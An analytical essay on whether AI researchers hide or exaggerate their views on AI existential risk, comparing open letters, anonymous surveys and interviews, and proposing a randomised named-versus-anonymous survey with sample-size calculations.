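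In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they wanted the companies to support "a culture of open criticism". They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raised safety concerns. In a statement quoted by Engadget, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said it was proud of its safety record.

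Some of these employees would have more protection today. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. Those provisions don't cover an engineer on another team or a safety researcher who posts her estimate of the risk on social media.

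The companies' preferences have also changed. In July 2026, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as companies once it was public. In its endorsement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. An OpenAI employee who called for tools to slow AI down was therefore agreeing with her employer.

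Criticising one's employer is riskier, though some people do it under their own names. Swante Scholz of Google added a comment to *Pacing the Frontier* that began, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". At companies whose leaders talk about the danger, employees who doubt it may even be the ones who feel out of step, though this is largely conjecture. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta wrote that good outcomes were the most likely. But both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their comments show only that staff could publicly express moderate views, not that they could dismiss the risk altogether.

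An October 2026 poll appears to show that fear of employers is widespread. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of the AI workers polled by the firm Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40 percent said they feared losing equity.

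We can't apply the 82 percent to AI researchers in general without knowing how the agency found its respondents and whom it counted as an AI worker. Movchan published the result on its own blog, and a startling figure is good publicity for a business. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82 percent would include someone who noticed that a demonstration exaggerated what a product could do and said nothing. Nearly a quarter of the respondents thought their company overstated its AI's capabilities, so some of those who kept silent may have been hiding doubts that the technology was powerful enough to be dangerous.

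### Signing without a name

Open letters give better evidence when they let people choose whether to reveal their names, because readers can count how many chose not to.

| Open letter | Date | Signers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence | June 2024 | 13 | 46% |
| We Will Not Be Divided | February 2026 | More than 450 | About 50% |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,134 | 24% |

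In "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the U.S. military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers checked that each signer worked for one of the two companies, so even those who signed anonymously had to trust the organisers with their identities. The figures in the table come from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The number of signers later rose to nearly 900.

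The letter had much the same purpose as a survey of second-order beliefs. Its signers accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their explanation: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Anonymous signatures serve this purpose if readers trust the organisers' checks, because readers only need to know how many people at each company agree.

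The numbers for *Pacing the Frontier* come from a copy of its list of signers made on 28 July 2026, and the list later grew slightly. A smaller share of its signers were anonymous than in the other two letters, which fits the idea that people hide their names from employers who might disapprove. Fortune (2026) reported that several of Anthropic's cofounders and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety had signed it, whereas the signers of the other two letters were demanding something from their own companies. The letters also differed in subject and in who heard about them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

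Differences between companies fit the idea less well. Thirty-five percent of Google's signers were anonymous, compared with 24 percent of Anthropic's and 18 percent each of OpenAI's and Meta's. If people left their names off mainly because they feared their employer, Anthropic should have had one of the lowest shares, since its chief executive signed. Yet its share was six points higher than OpenAI's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some of its employees may have wanted to avoid reporters or angry strangers, or to protect their chances with future employers.

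These percentages leave out anyone who was too frightened to sign even anonymously. Such a person might reasonably worry that her employer could find out. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* discusses this risk and proposes a pledge to stop working on more capable AI for some months if enough people at every leading company do the same. Names would stay secret until enough people had joined, but someone would have to verify that they worked where they said. The paper concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address.

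### Academic and professional colleagues

Colleagues at other institutions can't fire a researcher, but they review her papers and may help decide whether to hire her. Reviewers at the main machine-learning conferences don't normally see authors' names, which limits their power to punish her for her opinions. But hiring committees and potential collaborators know who she is and can easily find out what she said on a panel.

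The best evidence of what these colleagues think comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI that can do AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers promised anonymity and let the researchers review their quotations before publication.

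Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But university researchers were more sceptical than company researchers about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build ever better successors at an accelerating pace until they no longer need people. The two participants who disliked the term were both at universities. A scientist at a frontier AI company defended the word "singularity", another name for such a turning point, "though it is mocked". The scientist evidently knew the word could invite ridicule, but was willing to use it in a confidential interview.

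The divide between company and university researchers could exist without social pressure. Company researchers may have seen more capable models. People who expect an intelligence explosion may also be more likely to join a company that is trying to automate research. Or researchers may have adopted the opinions of the people they work with. Field and colleagues did not compare the interviews with what the same people had said in public, so they can't show that anyone was hiding a view.

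The sample was also small and unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of them came through recommendations or professional connections, including some made in a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues were affiliated with that programme, so a sceptic might have softened her doubts for them, much as Ruth might soften her worries for a panel. But they also asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which should have brought in some dissenters.

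Other evidence suggests that machine-learning researchers may look down on worried colleagues. More than half of those asked in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought that concern about future AI risks came largely from misunderstanding the research. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has talked off the record with many researchers at frontier AI companies, told Qureshi in June 2026 that people in Silicon Valley now use "doomer" almost as a slur, suggesting someone timid who would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. Technical AI safety work seems to her to carry less stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks.

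Sun thinks the label mainly affects careers, because young people who might have worked on safety choose higher-status work instead, such as building more capable models. If she is right, comparing private and public statements would miss much of the effect, because people who never join the field make no statements in it to compare.

### The AI safety community and its funders

In the AI safety community, which includes researchers, nonprofits and their funders, people might be more reluctant to give a low estimate of the risk than a high one. A foundation that gives money to prevent an AI catastrophe has little reason to fund someone who puts the chance at one in a million. Applicants know this and apply under their own names, but nobody appears to have shown that they raise their estimates as a result. They may not need to, if the people who apply already think the danger is serious.

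Attendees at the February 2026 summit gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the risk of an existential catastrophe, and the survey prompted an argument about such pressures. A critic accused the organisers of creating an "echo chamber". He said they had invited people partly for their similar ideas, given them memos by central figures in the same circle, then polled them and presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders. He thought the circle represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

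An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects people who share certain views, but thought the critic exaggerated the influence of the memos. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and several of the highlighted ones were not popular. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, although the organiser lacked full data on this.

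The critic was objecting mostly to selection and persuasion, which don't require anyone to misstate a belief. The memos he had in mind were also about the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to preventing this, while on average respondents leaned slightly towards devoting fewer to preventing a takeover by AI itself. If attendees were under pressure to conform, it was not simply pressure to sound as alarmed as possible about a takeover by AI itself.

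A commenter suggested judging such events by whether the organisers invite the strongest critics of the consensus from each of the main camps. This would be a useful check on who attends, but it would not show whether the critics felt free to speak.

Members of the community may also play down their concern when they talk to outsiders. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that people worried about AI should say what they believe instead of hiding or softening it. He thought listeners were more likely to take a worry seriously if the speaker treated it as sensible than if she seemed ashamed of it. If many people do soften their views for outsiders, the same researcher might round her estimate up at a safety workshop and down at a meeting with a legislator's staff.

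### Governments and the public

Officials seldom know what an individual researcher has said, and in a democracy they have few ways to punish her for a forecast, but they can put pressure on her employer or ignore her. Sun described "doomer" as "an extremely effective insult" in Washington policy debates, which would give anyone seeking influence there a reason to sound calm. In February 2026, she found policymakers still dismissing AI systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that repeat patterns without understanding. When she visited again in March, they were urgently looking for ideas because their constituents were worried. A researcher who had learned to play down the risk in February might have got a better hearing a month later by speaking plainly.

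In March 2026, employees of rival companies signed a court filing in support of Anthropic during its legal fight over the military use of AI. They said they had signed in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026). This shows that some researchers will publicly oppose the government when their employer hasn't, although opposing a military policy is different from estimating the risk of extinction.

Foreign researchers may have more to fear. The proposal for a conditional pledge points out that people on H-1B visas in the United States have 60 days to find a new sponsoring employer if they lose their jobs. It also suggests that researchers at Chinese companies could face closer government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job. These are reasonable guesses about what would deter people from joining a walkout, but they don't show that such fears change the probabilities people state.

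The public's likely reaction is even harder to predict. Someone who says there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and keeps building AI may sound honest, reckless or dishonest. Sun said that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. A researcher who expects that question may choose a more modest claim. Other people take the warnings literally and are angry that the work continues. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, which may have made others in the industry less eager to become well known.

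Researchers may also hide views other than worry from the public. Sun spoke privately with influential people in AI who did not much care whether humans remained in charge. At a workshop, one told her he was more worried about "the monkeys" still running things, meaning people. She doesn't think such opinions are common at the companies. But someone who held them could honestly give a high probability that humans will lose control and a low probability that the outcome will be bad. If he didn't explain why, a listener would probably wrongly assume he thought the technology was safe.

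### When opposite pressures cancel out

Opposite pressures can cancel out in an average, as they would among the professional society's members. Suppose a field has equal numbers of university and company researchers. In both situations in the table, 50% of the field is worried and 50% says so publicly, even though each group's public figure is off by 10 percentage points.

| Situation | University researchers | Company researchers | Whole field |
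|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure creates a division | 50% worried, 40% say so | 50% worried, 60% say so | 50% worried, 50% say so |
| Pressure hides a division | 40% worried, 50% say so | 60% worried, 50% say so | 50% worried, 50% say so |

The average gap is zero in both cases:

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

In the first situation, the two groups privately agree but seem to disagree, while in the second they privately disagree but sound the same. Neither situation would be visible in totals for the whole field.

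The errors cancel exactly only if the groups are the same size. If university researchers made up 70 percent of the field in the first situation, 46 percent of the field would say they were worried. The resulting 4-point gap would look like a small amount of hidden worry rather than two larger biases that partly cancel.

In an example from Hatz and Randahl, Democrats who believe that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election may be reluctant to admit it, while Republicans who don't believe it may be reluctant to say so. This is plausible, but earlier list experiments have not clearly demonstrated it. Hatz and Randahl note that many found apparent differences between groups, but none large enough to show statistically that the biases ran in opposite directions.

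Organisers could look for such biases among AI researchers by measuring the gap in each group separately. If AI Impacts had told a random half of its 2023 respondents that their answers would appear beside their names, it could have reliably detected gaps as small as about 7.5 points in each of two equal groups, which is enough to find the 10-point biases in the table. Comparing a direct question with a list experiment would probably have missed them, because it could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more in each group.

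Dividing people by employer might still not separate the pressures. A company's safety team and its sales staff may approve of different opinions, and a university researcher with a grant from an AI safety foundation may have more in common with the safety team than with other researchers at the university. Before assigning respondents to a named or an anonymous form, the organisers could instead ask whether the people whose opinion matters most to them would think worse of them for giving a high estimate of the risk or a low one. They could then measure the gap between named and anonymous answers separately for those who fear seeming alarmist and those who fear seeming complacent.

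## What would a gap, or its absence, show about agreement on AI risk?

Anonymous and public statements about AI risk could differ even if every researcher is honest. For example, 30 percent of AI researchers might say in an anonymous survey that they are highly concerned about existential risk, while about 90 percent of the researchers who sign an open letter are highly concerned. These figures alone wouldn't show that researchers feel pressure to sound alarmed in public.

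### Who signs a letter

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 300 are highly concerned. Twenty percent of the concerned researchers sign the letter, and 1 percent of the others also sign, perhaps because they like its proposals for reasons unrelated to extinction.

| | Highly concerned | Less concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Did not sign | 240 | 693 | 933 |
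| Whole field | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sixty of the 67 signers, or about 90 percent, are highly concerned, compared with 30 percent of the field. Nobody misstated a belief, so the whole difference comes from selection. Highly concerned researchers were 20 times as likely as others to sign.

To find the odds that a signer is concerned, multiply the odds for the whole field by the ratio of the two signing rates:

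(300/700) × (20%/1%) = 60/7

For a given mix of researchers, the share of signers who are concerned depends only on the ratio of the two groups' signing rates. If a letter attracted a tenth as many people from each group, about 90 percent of its signers would still be concerned. If concerned researchers were only three times as likely to sign as the others, the share would be 56 percent.

We can learn very little from the letter about the 240 concerned researchers who did not sign. Some may have censored themselves out of fear. Others may never have seen the letter, or may have thought its proposals wouldn't work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official's argument that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and a very worried researcher could agree with that. Surveyors could ask people anonymously whether they saw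 the letter, whether they signed it and why. If 90 percent of the signers also reported high concern anonymously, selection would be enough to explain the difference between them and the field.

Selection can distort the survey too. AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond. But only 10.3 percent of its 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Fifty-eight percent of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Even if that 58 percent included all the especially interested respondents, removing them would only lower the figure to 53 percent, and the median estimate would still be 5 percent.

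### Other explanations for a gap

Factors other than selection could also produce a gap, even if people answer honestly. The table lists the main possible explanations and the evidence that would help tell them apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fear | Researchers answer differently when chance decides that others will see their names, especially if someone could punish them |
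| Selection | People who spoke publicly give the same answers on an anonymous form |
| Different questions | The gap disappears when both settings use identical wording |
| Changed minds | The gap disappears when both sets of answers date from the same month |
| Duties of confidentiality | People state their opinions openly but leave out facts about their employers |
| Careful wording | Public statements are vaguer than private ones but don't contradict them |
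| Careless answers | Many anonymous respondents also fail check questions |
| Strategic answers | Anonymous answers change when respondents learn who will use the results |

AI researchers have had plenty of reasons to change their minds. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after a decade in AI, commented that the speed of progress kept surprising her, however often she updated her predictions. Tech Brew points out that University College London ran its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

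Opinions can change a lot in little more than a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, which may explain part of the change. But the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell, so people who expect AI sooner don't necessarily expect it to go worse.

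AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time, so it can measure how much private answers change between surveys. A public statement from 2026 that expresses more worry than an anonymous survey from 2023 suggests social pressure only if the difference is larger than the change in private answers over those three years.

Duties of confidentiality, which the signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained about, are harder to separate from fear. Suppose an employee bound by such a duty sees an unreleased model fail a safety test and raises her estimate of the risk from 5 to 20 percent. She can't tell an audience why. She might say 20 percent without giving her reasons, or she might say 5 percent because she can defend that figure with public evidence. If she keeps quiet because she gave her word, she isn't conforming to anyone's opinion, but if she does so because the company could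 sue her, then under social reference theory the lawsuit would be a penalty for speaking and her silence a response to pressure.

Careful wording can make a gap impossible to measure. Axios quotes a personal essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which he called a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Someone could honestly write that whether they privately put the probability at 2 percent or 50 percent.

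The anonymous answers may also be the misleading ones. Scientific American reports that critics complain that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and privacy violations. A respondent who agrees might enter 0 percent when she privately thinks 3, to avoid feeding that preoccupation. Someone who wants strict regulation might enter 30 percent when she thinks 10. Neither answer would change a median of 5 percent, because each is on the same side of it as the respondent's real view, but either would change the mean. Organisers who worry about strategic answers therefore have a reason to report the median, though answers that cross it, such as 10 percent from someone who thinks 3, can still change it.

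### When public and private answers match

Suppose half of all researchers put the risk from AI at 10 percent or more, both anonymously and under their own names. They may have studied the evidence and reported their conclusions honestly. They may also have internalised their colleagues' opinion, in which case they would give it even on an anonymous form because they believe it.

Many of them may simply have deferred to the same few people. A computer-vision researcher who has never studied existential risk might take her estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, much as a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis. O’Donovan and colleagues describe the public debate about AI as "dominated by a few powerful voices", so researchers who defer probably have a short list of people to defer to. This can be perfectly sensible, and nobody has to feel pressure. But the agreement that results is weaker evidence than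 it looks. If everyone's errors are about the same size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* opinions is only as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 researchers and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 10. Surveying another 9,000 researchers would barely change it.

The AI Impacts results are ambiguous on this point. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the usual median of 5 percent, but they are the most likely to repeat a figure they have heard or to pick a small round number. The median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5 percent in 2016, well before Hinton and other famous researchers began warning the public, so deference to those warnings can't fully explain the figure.

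Fear can also make anonymous and public answers match if people distrust the survey. A commenter on Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving true probabilities in an earlier survey, for fear of looking weird, even though the organisers had probably anonymised it. The commenter gave them anyway, including 65 percent for things respected colleagues might have put at 10. Someone more cautious would have written 10 percent on the form and said 10 percent in public. If everyone in a company believed management could read the forms, a survey there might find no gap, however strong the pressure to conform.

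A study could also find no gap even if some researchers misstate their views in public. Some may exaggerate their worry while others play it down, so that the errors cancel out. Or the gap may be too small for the study to detect. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical survey of 1,000 people, comparing a list experiment with a direct question, can reliably detect only gaps of more than 16 percentage points. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a survey therefore doesn't rule out that a tenth of the field is hiding its views.

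### How far should an undecided reader move?

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update on the result, a reader multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. If she starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and the ratio is *R*, her new probability that the hypothesis is true is *R* / (1 + *R*).

Suppose a reader wants to know whether social pressure changes what researchers say under their own names. She compares the signers of an open letter with the respondents to an anonymous survey. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance of finding a gap if pressure has an effect, and an 80 percent chance if it doesn't, because selection, different wording and different dates would probably create one anyway. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so finding a gap should raise her confidence that pressure has an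 effect only from 50 to 53 percent.

A randomised experiment would be far more informative, because it removes most of the other explanations. Researchers usually design an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a certain size, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Finding a gap is then 16 times as likely if there is an effect of that size as if there is none (0.80/0.05).

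| Hypothesis and evidence | Result | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Reader ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure changes public statements: letter and survey | Gap | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| | No gap | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Pressure changes public statements: randomised experiment | Gap | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| | No gap | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% |
| Private agreement rests mainly on conformity: randomised experiment | Gap | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
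| | No gap | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |

The last two rows concern a different hypothesis, that researchers privately agree mainly because they have conformed to one another. The percentages there are guesses, like those for the letter, based on the idea that a field which changes its members' beliefs is also somewhat more likely to make them guard their words. But internalised conformity usually leaves no gap, so finding none should move an undecided reader only from 50 to 44 percent on this hypothesis, even though the same experiment nearly settles whether people misstate their views.

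The conclusion also depends on what someone believed beforehand. A sceptic who thought there was a 20 percent chance that pressure changed public statements would raise that to 80 percent if the experiment found a gap, because starting odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 16, become 4 to 1.

### Do they agree, why, and are they right?

A gap doesn't fully answer even the first of these three questions, although people often treat it as an answer to all of them. Comparing averages doesn't show how widely opinions vary. Everyone in one field might put the risk at 10 percent, while in another field half say 0 percent and half say 20. Both fields average 10 percent, and if everyone is honest, neither has a gap. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 42 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, while 38 percent gave them at least a 10 percent chance. If the same people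 gave the same answers in public, the absence of a gap would show honest disagreement.

To learn why researchers agree, someone would have to observe how their beliefs form. Survey organisers could question doctoral students before they take jobs and every year afterwards. If those who joined a frontier AI company privately raised their estimates of AI risk towards their colleagues', conformity could explain the change, but so could having seen unreleased models. Comparing two teams with access to the same models would help. If newcomers who started with similar opinions came to disagree after joining different teams, information about the models could not easily explain it. But their teammates might still have persuaded them with different good arguments, which wouldn't be conformity.

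Neither a gap nor its absence would show whether researchers are right about AI risk. A medical student may believe that smoking causes cancer only because everyone around her does, and she is still right. Thousands of researchers could also reason honestly and independently from the same misleading evidence and be wrong. The London team, which ran one of the two largest surveys, said in a statement published by Responsible AI UK that the value of the experts' answers lay "not in their predictive power", but in what they revealed about how people close to the technology see its risks. AI Impacts, which ran the other, also concedes that researchers' forecasts are unreliable. Private answers are not necessarily more accurate than public ones, since the work on the Federal Reserve suggests that publicity can sometimes improve experts' advice.

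### The missing study

A better study would ask AI researchers the same question and randomly assign them to answer anonymously or under their own names, as Braghieri did with students. The organisers could use the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment within the next 100 years. The main result would be the share of people answering 10 percent or more, which was 41 percent in 2023. AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered. The organisers should do this in both settings, because someone may interpret "severe disempowerment" more narrowly if she knows her employer will read her answer.

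People in the anonymous group should use a shared link instead of a personal one and claim their payment on a separate site that can't connect them to their answers. With a shared link, a few might answer twice. The organisers should tell people in the named group that their answers will appear on a public page beside their names and employers, and then publish them. A false promise of publicity might work once, but AI researchers talk to one another, so participants in the next survey would be less likely to believe it.

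Some people would close the survey on learning that it was public. Suppose that half of the field puts the risk at 10 percent or more, and that a tenth of the named group leaves, all of them from the worried half. The worried share among those who remain is

(50 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 44%

The named group would then look almost 6 points less worried, although nobody gave a false answer. To prevent this, the organisers could ask everyone to agree to either condition before the draw. The researchers most afraid of being named would probably refuse, so the study would underestimate the effect of publicity on the field as a whole. The organisers should at least report how many refused.

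After answering for themselves, respondents should predict what share of each group will answer 10 percent or more. These predictions would help to interpret the gap:

| | Predictions for the anonymous group are accurate | Predictions for the anonymous group are too low |
|---|---|---|
| Less worry in the named group | Researchers know that colleagues are worried, but some still hide their own worry | Some researchers hide their worry, and most underestimate how common it is |
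| No gap | Researchers speak openly and know what their colleagues think | Researchers would admit their worry if asked, but colleagues have not noticed it |

Both situations in the right-hand column are pluralistic ignorance, but people misstate their views in only one of them. If researchers predicted a large gap and the study found none, they would be wrongly suspecting one another of hiding their views, and publishing the result could correct that mistake.

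The organisers could easily add a few checks. They could ask people in the anonymous group whether they believed nobody could identify them, since a zero gap among those who doubted it would show very little. They could also time the answers. If people in the named group took longer and gave fewer round numbers, the public setting may have made them think harder. To learn about researchers who ignore surveys, the organisers could adopt a suggestion from AI Impacts and offer some randomly chosen people much more than the usual $50. If the larger payment brought in many people with lower estimates, the ordinary sample was probably more worried than researchers as a whole.

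### How many researchers would it take?

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering 10 percent or more in the two groups, and *d* is the difference between them. If the shares are 40 and 50 percent, *n* is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. The study would need 770 people, fewer than a third of the number who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

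The organisers could replace the anonymous question with a list experiment to protect people who don't trust the form, but they would need many more participants. According to Blair and colleagues, a typical list estimate from 2,000 people has about 14 times the variance of a direct one. Based on their average figures for the harmless items, the study would need about 5,600 people if it split them equally between the named question and the list, or about 4,200 if it gave the list to four people out of five.

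| Comparison with the named group | People needed | Invitations needed if 15% respond |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous direct question | 770 | 5,100 |
| Double-list experiment | 2,500 | 17,000 |
| Single-list experiment | 4,200 | 28,000 |

AI Impacts found only 18,459 working addresses in 2023, so a single-list experiment would need more researchers than the six venues could supply. A double list would need nearly all of them, even without a placebo item to check whether the lists made people undercount. A well-protected anonymous form is the better choice unless a pilot shows that many researchers distrust it.

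Results by employer would require a larger sample than the basic study. The organisers would need 770 university researchers and 770 company researchers to detect a 10-point gap in each group separately, and about 3,100 people in all to show that one group's gap was 10 points larger than the other's. Opposite pressures would be easier to detect. If publicity lowered stated concern by 10 points at universities and raised it by 10 points at companies, 770 people split evenly between the groups would be enough to detect the 20-point difference. The average gap across all 770 would be about zero, so the organisers should commit to the comparison by employer before they see any answers.

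At a single frontier AI company with 200 researchers, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more, even if all of them took part. The organisers would do better to combine several companies, which would also make it harder for any employer to work out who had said what.
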